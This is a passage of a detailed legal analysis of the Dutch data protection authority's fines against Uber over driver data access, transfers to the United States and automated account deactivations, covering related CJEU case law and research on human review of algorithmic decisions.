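The files were direct evidence of how Uber answered access requests, and the AP relied on their format when it imposed the first fine. They were probably weaker evidence of how Uber deactivated drivers. In its press release *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), PersonalData.IO says its research revealed that Uber deactivated drivers automatically, without warning or any chance to appeal. The press release does not explain how PersonalData.IO established this. A driver's data might show when an account closed, but the lack of any trace of a human review would not prove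 that none took place.

### The complaint and its dates

The CNIL received the complaint on 12 June 2020, according to the AP's decision on the first fine, *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023). The LDH filed it for 21 drivers, and another 151 joined later, bringing the total to 172. The LDH gives the same total and year.

Other accounts differ slightly. The CNIL refers to "more than 170 drivers". The AP's August 2026 announcement gave the number as 171, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. PersonalData.IO also puts the total at 171, writing that Ben Ali filed the complaint in 2019 with 170 other drivers. For the formal complaint, 172 drivers and June 2020 are the safest figures, because the AP gives an exact date and explains the total. The group may have begun its work in 2019, which would explain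 the earlier date.

On 29 September 2020 the LDH added a second complaint, about data transfers. Two months earlier, in its Schrems II judgment, the CJEU had struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement that many companies used to send personal data to the United States. The LDH argued that Uber's legal basis for sending drivers' data there was now unclear. The CNIL forwarded this complaint to the AP on 11 January 2021.

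It is unclear when the drivers first complained to the authorities about automated deactivation. The CNIL's 2026 statement describes the complaint as "supplemented in 2021" and lists automated decisions among the complaint's subjects. Its earlier statements, *UBER* (2024) and *Data transfers outside the EU* (2024), mention only access, information and transfers. The drivers may have added deactivation to the complaint in 2021, or the CNIL may have described only the parts of the complaint relevant to each fine.

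### How the two authorities divided the work

The AP was the lead authority because Uber's headquarters were in Amsterdam. The French drivers' contracts were also with Uber B.V., the Dutch company. The AP fined both Uber B.V. and its American parent because they jointly decided how to use drivers' data, which Uber did not dispute.

The AP questioned Uber, wrote the investigation reports, heard the company's defence and took the decisions. The CNIL assisted throughout, and authorities in other countries could also give input. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch SA imposes a fine of 290 million euro on Uber* lists every national authority as a concerned authority in the transfer case except those of Bulgaria, Cyprus, Iceland, Latvia, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg and Slovenia.

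The AP handled the complaint as separate cases, and the two it finished first followed the same steps.

| Step | Information and access | Transfers to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| AP sends Uber its investigation report | 8 July 2022 | 13 April 2023 |
| Uber replies in writing | 15 September 2022 | 9 June 2023 |
| AP hears Uber in person | 12 January 2023 | 5 July 2023 |
| AP decides | 11 December 2023 | 22 July 2024 |
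| CNIL announces the fine | 31 January 2024 | 26 August 2024 |

In both cases, the AP had finished most of its fact-finding by the time of the report, but more than a year passed before the decision.

### The €10 million fine for poor information

The first fine concerned how Uber informed drivers about their data and handled their requests. The AP found breaches of Articles 12 and 13 of the GDPR, which require companies to inform people clearly and make it easy to exercise their rights.

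One breach concerned the request form. To find it in the app, a driver had to open the menu and go through "Help", "Account and app issues", "Legal concerns", "Request your personal Uber data" and "Submit a privacy inquiry". Uber replied that the GDPR sets no maximum number of steps, that long menus work badly on a small screen, and that drivers who used the app every day could easily manage six clicks. The AP agreed that an app may spread its options over several menus, but found that few people would look for a privacy form under "Legal concerns", and that the vague labels and the number of steps together made the form too hard to reach. The breach ended on 17 February 2022, when Uber introduced a Privacy Center in the app.

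Uber defended the CSV files as a universal format that, unlike a PDF, lets people analyse their data. The AP accepted the format but objected that Uber had not explained how to open the files as a table. To defend providing the notes in English, Uber pointed out that French drivers must pass an exam that tests English at level A2, the second-lowest on the European scale. The AP replied that a candidate needs only four correct answers out of twenty in English and can offset a poor English mark with better marks in other subjects. Someone at A2 can read a menu or a timetable, but 26 pages on telematics are much harder. Uber began offering the notes in French and other languages on 29 June 2022.

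The AP also found three faults in Uber's privacy statement:

- **Storage periods.** Uber said it kept data for as long as it needed them for purposes such as safety and fraud prevention. It argued that listing every period, by country and sometimes by city, could add hundreds of pages. The AP accepted that Uber could give criteria instead, but found the ones in the statement too general for a driver to work out any period.
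- **Transfers abroad.** Uber did not name the countries to which it sent data. It said it would have to list all 72 countries where it offered its app. The AP held that drivers needed the names, as well as a way to consult the safeguards that applied.
- **Data portability.** This is the right to take one's data to another service. Uber said that the phrase "receiving data" covered it, but the AP found that the phrase could just as well mean ordinary access. Uber named the right explicitly from 3 November 2022.

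Uber also argued that the rules were too vague to justify a punishment. The AP answered that a law may use general terms because lawmakers cannot foresee every case. But it dropped two breaches of Article 15 alleged by its own investigators, for lack of evidence, and said they had been wrong to ignore newer ways to reach the form.

The AP rated the seriousness of the breaches as "low" and fined Uber €5 million for its handling of requests and €5 million for its privacy statement. About 120,000 drivers had been active in Europe during the period, but the AP found no sign of substantial harm to them, and Uber had given at least some of the required information.

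Uber said publicly that the AP had found only a few "low impact" issues and had dismissed the vast majority of the drivers' claims as unfounded, according to IAPP's *Netherlands' AP fines ride sharing company 10M euro* (2024). The first part fairly describes the AP's own rating. The second is hard to check because the decision covers only the five problems in the investigation report, all of which the AP upheld at least in part.

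### The €290 million fine for transfers to the United States

The second case began with the LDH's September 2020 complaint. Uber stores drivers' data on its parent company's servers in the United States. The data include locations, photos, payment records, identity documents and, for some drivers, criminal and medical records.

Under the GDPR, a company may send personal data outside Europe only if the data remain well protected there. After Privacy Shield ended, companies usually relied on standard contractual clauses, terms written by the European Commission in which the recipient promises to protect the data. Uber had these clauses in the agreement between its Dutch and American companies, but removed them on 6 August 2021, less than four months after the AP told it of the investigation. It then had no recognised safeguard until 27 November 2023, when it joined Privacy Shield's successor,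 the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The AP found that the transfers between those dates breached Article 44.

In June 2021 the Commission published new clauses and stated that companies could not use them where the GDPR already applied directly to the recipient. Uber believed that this described its American parent, so it removed the existing clauses. According to Alvarez, Jehl and colleagues (2025), in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €290 Million*, Uber also relied on a question-and-answer document in which the Commission said the same.

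Uber's main defence was that the GDPR already bound the American company, so the data had full protection and the transfer rules added nothing. The AP answered that European authorities find it difficult to enforce the GDPR against a company in the United States, where other laws also apply and intelligence agencies can gain access to the data. It saw the transfer rules as an extra layer of protection for this situation.

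Uber also denied that it had transferred any data, since drivers entered it in an app that sent it straight to the United States. The AP was not convinced, because drivers had to use the app to work and Uber had decided which data to collect and where to send it. The AP gave the example of a driver who visits one of Uber's European support centres, where an employee helps him take his profile photo and upload it from his own phone. By Uber's reasoning, the driver alone would have sent the photo to the United States.

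Uber argued as a fallback that the transfers were necessary for its contracts, an exception the GDPR allows. Alvarez and colleagues report that the AP replied that the exception does not cover systematic, repeated transfers within a lasting business relationship, and that Uber seemed to use central servers in the United States for efficiency. The AP also counted it as a transfer when an employee in Europe typed a driver's account number into the American system to answer an access request.

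Uber's defence was much stronger here than in the first case. The Commission had indicated that its clauses did not fit Uber's situation, and had not produced any that did. Alvarez and colleagues, lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, conclude that the decision casts doubt on whether companies can rely on the Commission's guidance at all. But the Commission had not told Uber that it could do without any safeguard, and the AP held that Uber could have known from the GDPR and the case law that it needed one.

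The AP rated the seriousness of this breach as "high", which is why the fine was 29 times as large as the first. Uber called the decision "flawed and unjustified", according to Out-Law News (2024). Uber challenged both fines, and both cases were still pending in August 2026.

### Why the deactivations came last

Neither authority has publicly explained the order of the three decisions. One likely reason is that the earlier cases were easier to prove. Investigators could count the steps in a menu, read a privacy statement and see that a contract no longer contained the clauses. To show that software alone had deactivated drivers, they had to establish what, if anything, Uber's staff did before each kind of deactivation. The Amsterdam courts had reached opposite conclusions on a similar question in 2021 and 2023.

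The law was also still developing. The CJEU gave its first major judgment on Article 22, in the SCHUFA case, on 7 December 2023, four days before the AP imposed the €10 million fine. The AP had good reason to consider that judgment before imposing a very large fine under Article 22, but nothing published shows that it waited for the ruling. If the drivers did not raise deactivation until 2021, that would also have delayed the case.

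By 2024, the AP already knew something about deactivation. In its decision on data transfers, it noted that an average rating below 4.5 out of 5 could formerly lead to a driver's exclusion, a figure it took from the 2021 Amsterdam employment ruling. (The invented example of the two drivers' ratings used the same threshold.) The AP also quoted Uber's own statement that drivers depended on income from the app for their daily living. Uber had said this to defend its data transfers, but the statement would make it difficult for the company to argue later that blocking an account had no significant effect on a driver.

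### What six years meant for the drivers

The drivers waited six years and two months, from the complaint of 12 June 2020 to the decision of 17 August 2026. A driver who lost their account in 2018 waited about eight years for an authority to rule on the practice.

Uber made the request form easier to find and translated the notes while the AP was still investigating, well before the first fine. By the time of the 2026 decision, it had also stopped the automated deactivations, according to the AP's statement as reported by PPC Land. These changes mostly helped people who were still driving for Uber. The money from a fine goes to the state, and a fine does not reopen a driver's account or replace lost earnings. Drivers who want compensation have to claim it separately. The LDH's lawyer, Jérôme Giusti, said in 2024 that his clients were considering this.

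The delay also affected the employment cases. After the first fine, the LDH said the decision should finally give drivers access to their data, but only once Uber's appeal was over. This may have been too optimistic, because the 2023 decision fined Uber but did not order it to hand over any files.

The British-backed lawsuits in Amsterdam began a month after the French complaint and led to an appeal judgment on Article 22 more than three years before the AP's decision. But that judgment settled only the claimants' own cases, while the AP could examine how Uber treated drivers across Europe.

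## Rulings and guidance on what counts as a decision and as human review, 2023 to 2026

When the AP began investigating Uber in April 2021, courts had said very little about Article 22. By the time it imposed the fine, the CJEU had given two major judgments on automated decisions, and the AP had published its own views on human review. Both judgments concern credit scores, which are similar to fraud flags in that software assesses a person and the result may settle what happens to them. The CJEU's reading of a law normally applies from the day the law took effect, so the judgments also matter for what Uber did between 2018 and 2022.

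### When a score is itself a decision

The German company SCHUFA predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but called the individual factors and their weights a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

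The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in June 2020. OQ challenged the rejection in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

A score affects nobody until a lender uses it, so SCHUFA's argument seemed reasonable. But accepting it would have left OQ unable to get an explanation from either company. The lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it because it would not have counted as making a decision. Companies could have avoided Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

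In December 2023 the CJEU set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply, and found that the score met them all:

- There must be a decision. The CJEU read this word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low, so the score itself affected OQ significantly.

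The score was therefore an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The CJEU did not say how strongly. A comment on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, points out that the CJEU took the premise that lenders draw strongly on the score from the Wiesbaden court's description of how they behave. Anyone using the judgment against another company would need similar evidence about that company. The CJEU also left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German law on scoring was a valid exception to the prohibition on automated decisions. If it was not, SCHUFA had broken the prohibition.

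Under the SCHUFA judgment, a fraud flag at Uber may already have been a decision, even if staff in Kraków confirmed it before Uber permanently deactivated the account. In a letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, the Dutch government interpreted SCHUFA to mean that Article 22 applies if the outcome depends mainly on an automated score, even when a human makes the final decision.

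Applying this to Uber raises two difficulties. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, whereas Uber both produced the flag and acted on it, so a driver could ask Uber about both steps. It is also unclear what a high rate of agreement between reviewers and the software proves, since careful reviewers will confirm most flags if the software is accurate. Their work would pass the Article 29 Working Party's test, but the outcome would still follow the flag in almost all cases, as in SCHUFA. The CJEU did not have to deal with such a case. It would be sensible to treat a very high rate of agreement as a reason to examine the review closely, not as proof that the review was a formality.

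A rating threshold is much simpler, because the number always determines the outcome. Passenger ratings are a weak basis for a company to claim human involvement in the decision, because a passenger who gives two stars for a detour is judging one trip. They don't know the driver's average and can't stop the deactivation.

### The AP's view of flags and consequences

Almost two years before it fined Uber, the AP explained its interpretation of the SCHUFA judgment in advice on software that the Dutch tax authority uses to select returns for a manual check. The government wanted to know whether this required a new law. The AP's answer, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) ("Advice on Article 22 GDPR and automated selection tools"), addresses public bodies, but much of it interprets terms that apply equally to companies.

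The AP considers any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual to be a decision. This excludes very little, so most of the argument has to be about how serious the consequences are. The AP also said a human must step in after the software produces its result but before the person suffers the consequences. An authority doesn't need a special law to let software pick out risky cases if an official meaningfully reviews each one before anything happens to the person. The official has to know how the selection rule works. If the computer in effect decides who gets a home visit and the official doesn't understand why, the decision is still solely automated.

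By this reasoning, a ride-hailing company needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 if a fraud flag blocks a driver before anyone has reviewed the file.

The AP added that a flag can have significant effects apart from the decision that a human reviews. This could happen if an organisation stores the flag and uses it against the person again, or shares it with others. The AP cited the Amsterdam appeal rulings, in which it mattered that a fraud accusation could lead to a report to the regulator or the loss of a taxi licence. Reviewing whether to reopen a driver's account would not undo the effects of a flag that the company had already shared.

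The advice also helps show when a numerical threshold involves profiling. The tax authority is profiling if it selects returns above a certain amount because people who declare such amounts often make mistakes, since it assumes something about each person that may not be true. If it selects them because a different tax rate applies above that amount, it is only applying the law to a fact. A minimum customer rating looks more like profiling if the company treats a low average as a prediction of poor service. The distinction affects how a company must describe its system more than whether Article 22 applies.

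The AP had not investigated the tax authority, the Belastingdienst, when it gave this advice. It later asked for a plan to test the selection tools, with a deadline of 1 December 2025. The tax authority's reply said the AP was concerned, among other things, that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority could not yet show that it did. Uber had the same difficulty proving meaningful human intervention in the Amsterdam appeal court.

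### What explanation a person can demand

The second CJEU case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

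CK then had a final judgment in her favour but still no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had sent her nothing new. CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court found good reason to doubt what the agency had told her. The information she had received showed her to be very creditworthy, which made it hard to understand why she had been refused a €10 contract.

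The Vienna court appointed an expert, who recommended that the agency disclose at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's answer.

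On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. The court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision they don't understand. Finding the right in Article 15 itself largely resolved the old dispute about Recital 71, which mentions such an explanation but is not binding.

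The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not follow them. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how much different data would have changed the result. But the agency would also have to explain any difference between the score it had reported to CK and the one that led to the refusal, which a general leaflet about credit scoring could not do.

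In an explanation of this kind, the company might tell a driver flagged for account sharing that its software recorded two sign-ins 40 kilometres apart within ten minutes (the figures are invented), and that it would not have flagged him if both had come from the same place. An honest driver could then look for evidence that his phone had reported the wrong location. The company could give a driver removed for low ratings his average rating, the minimum required and the number of trips it had counted, so that he could check the calculation and see how far he had fallen short.

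The details in the fraud example could also help a dishonest driver avoid detection, as Uber objected in Amsterdam. Austrian law generally refused access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that national law may not settle such conflicts in advance. A company that considers part of the explanation secret must show that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Amsterdam appeal court had already rejected Uber's complete refusal in 2023, but the CJEU went further by taking the final decision about secrecy away from the company.

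It is less clear how this should work in practice. Read literally, the judgment requires a company to go to an authority whenever it withholds something, even if the person has not complained. Authorities could receive thousands of these requests. If the duty begins only after a complaint, the driver has to start a procedure that may take years, and for the French drivers it took six.

The Dun & Bradstreet judgment concerns requests under Article 15. The AP fined Uber under Article 13, which applies when a company collects the data, usually well before it makes any decision. The CJEU treats the two duties as parts of a whole, but a company can't explain a result before it exists. The judgment is therefore a better guide to what Uber would owe a driver after a deactivation than to what it should have put in its privacy notice.

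### The AP's draft on explanations

The AP used this distinction in draft guidelines published on 21 April 2026. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two kinds of explanation. Companies should always give a general explanation, usually before the decision, covering the categories of data and the overall weight of the factors. They should give a specific explanation on request, covering the person's own data, the weight of each factor in their case, and any intermediate scores or categories the software produced.

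The AP wants companies to present this information in layers, starting with a short overview of people's rights and the most important data. It advises against words such as "may" and "possibly", citing an Amsterdam court that had found them unclear. This would rule out a common style of privacy notice, in which a company says it may use automated systems without saying whether it does.

A company may limit an explanation to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system. But it has to point to a specific risk, tell the person that it has left something out, and say why. It should still explain what the algorithm does, even if it can't disclose the algorithm itself.

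The 31-page draft was open for comments until 26 May, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026). In *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a conference announcement for a workshop that month, the AP said it would publish the guidance later in the year. It was also concerned that companies were building large language models into workplace software, which would make decisions harder to explain.

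On the day it published the draft, the AP released a survey of Dutch residents by the research firm Invior. Nearly two in five respondents did not know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes an important decision about them, according to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026). The survey covered the general public, so it doesn't measure what Uber drivers knew. But it supports the CJEU's view that Article 22 is a prohibition, because a right that people had to invoke would do little for those who didn't know about it.

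### Enforcement in other countries

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, applied these rules to platform work several years before the Uber fine. In 2021 it fined Foodinho, the Glovo group's Italian food-delivery company, €2.6 million. Foodinho scored its riders, and those with low scores could lose work, but it had no proper procedure for them to reach a human or contest the result. A few weeks later the Garante fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million, partly for not being open about how its software assigned orders and shifts.

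In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho another €5 million in a case closer to Uber's. It began investigating after the press reported that a rider had died in a road accident during a delivery and that Foodinho had then sent him a standard message deactivating his account. The Garante found that Foodinho used automated systems to allocate orders and block riders without the safeguards in Article 22. This is an extreme example, but almost any employee who reviewed the case first would have stopped the message.

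The later cases in Austria and Germany mostly concern credit, and PPC Land (2026) lists three. Austria's authority ruled in September 2025 that certain automated credit-scoring indicators were unlawful under Article 22. In November, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it calculated individual scores. In August 2026, the month of the Uber fine, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that had run automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes. The Berlin case suggests that authorities will apply Article 22 to businesses that use scores to choose their customers, as well as to the agencies that produce the scores.

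### What the AP expects of human reviewers

The Working Party's guidelines covered meaningful human involvement in a few lines. In March 2025 the AP published a much more detailed draft for consultation, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which closely examines the conditions in which reviewers work.

Reviewers should be able to consider facts that the software doesn't have. In one of the AP's examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse employee as underperforming because he clocked in late, but a reviewer can see that he had a dentist's appointment. In another example, which is close to Uber's ratings, a delivery service's software uses a customer's rating to decide whether a complaint deserves investigation. An employee separately judges whether the complaint is specific and serious or might just be harassment. The company acts only after both assessments.

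The AP warns that what the screen shows can influence the reviewer. A red risk score suggests guilt, and the first thing people see tends to affect how they read the rest. The AP cites an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2021), in which 2,140 members of the public made simulated decisions about bail and government loans. Participants who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk, which made them more cautious in the loan task, where they granted 8.3% less aid. Similarly, a reviewer who opens a driver's file under the heading "fraud" may start by looking for fraud.

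Reviewers also need enough time, though the AP sets no minimum because decisions differ so much. They need real freedom to disagree. The AP describes a manager who sees at once that an alert concerns the wrong employee but has never learned how to correct the system.

To find out whether the review works, a company can count how often its staff reject the software's result. It can also plant false results to see if staff notice, and have them decide some cases without the software. It can mix in people whom the software never flagged, so that reviewers don't assume everyone in the queue did something wrong.

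In the AP's summary of the responses, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), some respondents argued that meaningful review is impossible if nobody can explain the algorithm in terms that people understand. Others feared that organisations would blame individual reviewers for mistakes caused by the system's design. Several asked about the document's legal status and wanted the AP to also explain "decision" and "significantly affects".

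The final version appeared on 23 July 2025. The AP's announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), called it practical help and left those two terms for later guidance. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the AP kept its four themes of people, technology, process and governance, and expects organisations to monitor how often reviewers overrule the software. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a checklist on human oversight in May 2026 and likewise said that it had not designed the list as a "formal compliance assessment tool" (EDPS, 2026). A company that follows this advice will have much better evidence to show a court than Uber had in Amsterdam, but the court could still rule against it.

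### Whether human review protects people

Article 22 relies on people being able to recognise when the software is wrong. Research on whether they can is fairly discouraging, although little of it deals with drivers or fraud.

Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into groups that received different kinds of help. Staff could change the result, but AlgorithmWatch, a German research organisation, reported in 2019 that they had questioned fewer than one in a hundred. According to the AP's consultation paper, this was partly because the system recorded every change and a trainer warned staff that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. The EDPS also blames heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*.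 The low figure doesn't show how many results were wrong, and staff who feared overruling the algorithm were unlikely to find out.

Police in London had more reason to check, because an error meant stopping the wrong person in the street. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six trials of live facial recognition for a 2019 report. The software produced 42 matches with people on a watchlist. Officers rejected 16 of them as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22, and 14 of those, nearly two-thirds, were the wrong person. The officers' checks may still have spared up to 16 people a stop. The sample is small, and the officers had to decide quickly from a photograph, which is harder than reading a file.

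In a larger experiment published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from a fair one. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

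Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found something similar in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They had 528 people choose between comparably qualified job applicants of different races. Without AI advice, participants chose applicants of each race at equal rates. When a simulated AI system favoured one race, they favoured it too in up to 90% of cases.

These two experiments show that reviewers are bad at noticing bias, but bias is especially hard to see one case at a time. A recommendation to hire one of two equally good applicants looks reasonable whatever the reason behind it, and the reviewer loses nothing by following it. With a false accusation of fraud, the file may contain evidence that disproves it, such as a record of a closed bridge that explains a detour. The experiments therefore give little reason to trust reviewers to discover that software flags drivers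 from one group too often, but they are weaker evidence on whether a reviewer can clear an innocent driver.

Critics add that weak review can itself do harm. At an EDPS event in 2024, Ben Green and the researcher Ben Wagner warned that reviewers can take the blame for a badly designed system. The AP's paper compares weak review to a plaster on an already broken process.

The best evidence for human review comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Unlike the participants in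 the hiring experiments, the staff had independent information from the caller and earlier records.

Defenders can therefore argue that the failures elsewhere come from poor working conditions and missing information, which an organisation can fix. This is a good reason to contact a driver before deciding, because the driver may know something that isn't in the company's data. But the defence depends heavily on employers being willing to pay for slow, careful work, and many of them bought the software to avoid it.

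How often reviewers disagree with the software doesn't show whether they reject the right flags. Suppose the software flags 1,000 drivers, 100 of whom are honest, and reviewers dismiss 50 of the flags. They may have cleared half of the honest drivers, or cleared 50 cheats and removed every honest driver. The rejection rate is 5% either way. The planted cases that the AP recommends can help distinguish these outcomes, because the company already knows the right answers.

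## What the Dutch authority decided in August 2026

According to the authorities, the AP found that for three kinds of deactivation, software blocked the account with no prior human review. The decision therefore hardly concerns the quality of human review, which the AP discusses at length in its guidance.

The AP took the decision on Monday 17 August 2026, according to CTV News' *Netherlands fines Uber 825M euros for suspending driver accounts*. Reuters reported it that Friday after seeing the document, and the AP confirmed it later the same day. The fine is addressed to Uber B.V. in Amsterdam and its American parent, Uber Technologies Inc. The AP aligned the decision with other European data protection authorities, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber fined nearly €825million over automated driver account blocking*. The European Data Protection Board published an official summary on 8 October.

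Reports disagree about when the violation took place. The Board's summary and Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, give 2018 to 2022. CTV News and Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, give 2020 to 2022. The longer period is safer to use because both the official summary and a news agency that had seen the decision give it. The violation can't have begun before 25 May 2018, when the GDPR started to apply. Neither the Board nor the CNIL gives exact dates, so a driver who lost an account in late 2022 can't tell whether the finding covers their case.

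### Three kinds of deactivation

Uber's software monitored driving behaviour and customer feedback, and could block an account in three situations. The European Data Protection Board and the CNIL describe these situations in nearly the same way.

| Deactivation | Trigger | Human assessment before the block, according to the AP | Uber's public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, for suspected fraud | Conduct that the software treated as a sign of fraud | None | Usually brief |
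| Temporary, for low ratings | Customer ratings that were too low | None | No separate response reported |
| Permanent, for low ratings | Customer ratings that stayed too low | None | Never automated |

Sterling gives two examples of suspected fraud, one in which Uber's systems determined that a driver had taken an unnecessary detour to inflate the fare, and another in which a driver had accepted a trip without, according to the systems, intending to complete it.

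Both accusations depend on the driver's intent, which location data and trip records can only suggest. A long route might be fraud, or the passenger might have asked to drop off a friend on the way. A driver who accepts a trip and then cancels may be gaming the app or have a flat tyre. An employee could often find out the reason by asking.

The list does not include permanent deactivation for fraud, which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined in 2023. Uber says its staff always reviewed such cases, and the AP's published findings don't contradict this. That review came after a temporary deactivation, so its quality would not affect the AP's finding on fraud.

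### How Article 22 applies to each practice

All three practices clearly involved decisions, because Uber's software changed the status of drivers' accounts. The AP therefore did not have to address the question the CJEU faced in the SCHUFA case, which was whether a score alone was a decision.

The CNIL reports a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process" for all three practices, which would make the decisions solely automated. This claim is stronger than the one that succeeded in the Amsterdam appeal, where Uber described a team of reviewers but could not show that they had done much. If the AP is right, it did not need to assess how competent the reviewers were or how long they spent on each file.

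The stronger claim, that there was no human review, is also easier to disprove. A reliable record showing that an employee assessed a driver's file before the block would disprove it for that driver, but might not disprove a finding that Uber's reviews were superficial. It is unclear whether the AP argued the latter as a fallback, because the public summaries mention only the absence of review.

The authorities consider the effect on drivers significant because of lost earnings. A permanent deactivation for low ratings easily qualifies, because it ends the driver's work through the app. For temporary deactivations, the European Data Protection Board says that drivers lost their income "via Uber" while the block lasted. That wording leaves room for the objection that a driver who also used Bolt could keep working there, and that a driver who had the day off lost no income.

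The regulators' guidelines cover decisions with the potential to affect someone significantly, so temporary deactivation could count even if, as Uber could argue, it did not seriously affect drivers like these. Many drivers depended on Uber for a living, as the company had told the AP in the data transfer case, and a rule that blocks every flagged driver will affect them too.

The AP found a violation, so either Uber raised no exceptions to Article 22 or the AP rejected all those it raised. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, a vendor's blog analysis, points out that the AP did not say which in its announcement.

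Uber's most plausible exception was probably that it needed to block suspected fraudsters immediately to perform its contracts with drivers. This argument is stronger when a driver keeps accepting trips and never turns up, because more passengers could be left waiting while someone reviews the case. It is weaker when a driver inflates a fare, because Uber can refund the passenger the next day.

The same argument is very weak for low ratings. A low average builds up over a number of trips, so Uber could normally have had an employee review the file while the driver kept working. A passenger's report of dangerous driving might justify faster action, but it would do so whatever the driver's average.

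The AP apparently did not require drivers to object before it could find a violation. The decision, as quoted by The Next Web, refers to drivers' "right not to be subject to automated decision-making", while the European Data Protection Board writes that Uber violated a prohibition. This difference in wording has had little practical effect since the SCHUFA judgment, which Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, also reads as confirming the prohibition.

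### The failure to inform drivers

The AP's second finding is that Uber "violated the right to be informed", in the words of the decision quoted by The Next Web. The European Data Protection Board lists Article 13, the duty to inform, as the legal basis. The AP had already fined Uber in 2023 for other gaps in its privacy statement, such as vague storage periods.

AP spokesman Mark Schenkel described the problem a little differently. He said Uber gave drivers too little information about why it deactivated their accounts, which kept them from properly understanding and challenging the decisions (Newman, 2026, *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations*). Article 13 concerns what a company tells people in advance, whereas the reason for blocking a particular driver exists only later.

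The two descriptions can be reconciled. A driver who doesn't know which conduct the software flags as suspicious will learn little from a later message saying he committed fraud. Schenkel may also have been simplifying for a journalist, or the AP may have examined the deactivation messages too. The published accounts don't show which explanation is correct.

In 2021, the LDH complained that Uber removed drivers after sending "automatic and strictly identical messages", all written from the same template (translated from Clavey, 2026, *Uber : 825 millions d’euros d’amende pour la suspension automatique de chauffeurs*). Identical messages are weak evidence that software made the decisions, because companies also use templates after an employee has decided. They are better evidence that drivers did not get the information they needed.

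Suppose a driver completes sixty trips in a week and then gets a message from Uber saying it has noticed fraudulent activity. He may have a good explanation for the trip that caused the problem, but he doesn't know which trip it was or whether the complaint concerns his route, a cancellation or something else, so he can only deny everything. If the message identified the trip and the detour, he could say that the passenger had asked for an extra stop, and an employee could check with the passenger.

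Despite this finding, Uber may have told drivers something about its automated decisions. The Amsterdam litigation showed that its privacy notice had given the deactivation of users found to have committed fraud as an example of such a decision. If the AP considered that notice, it presumably found it too vague about how the software worked or what drivers stood to lose. A notice about fraud would also not have covered ratings.

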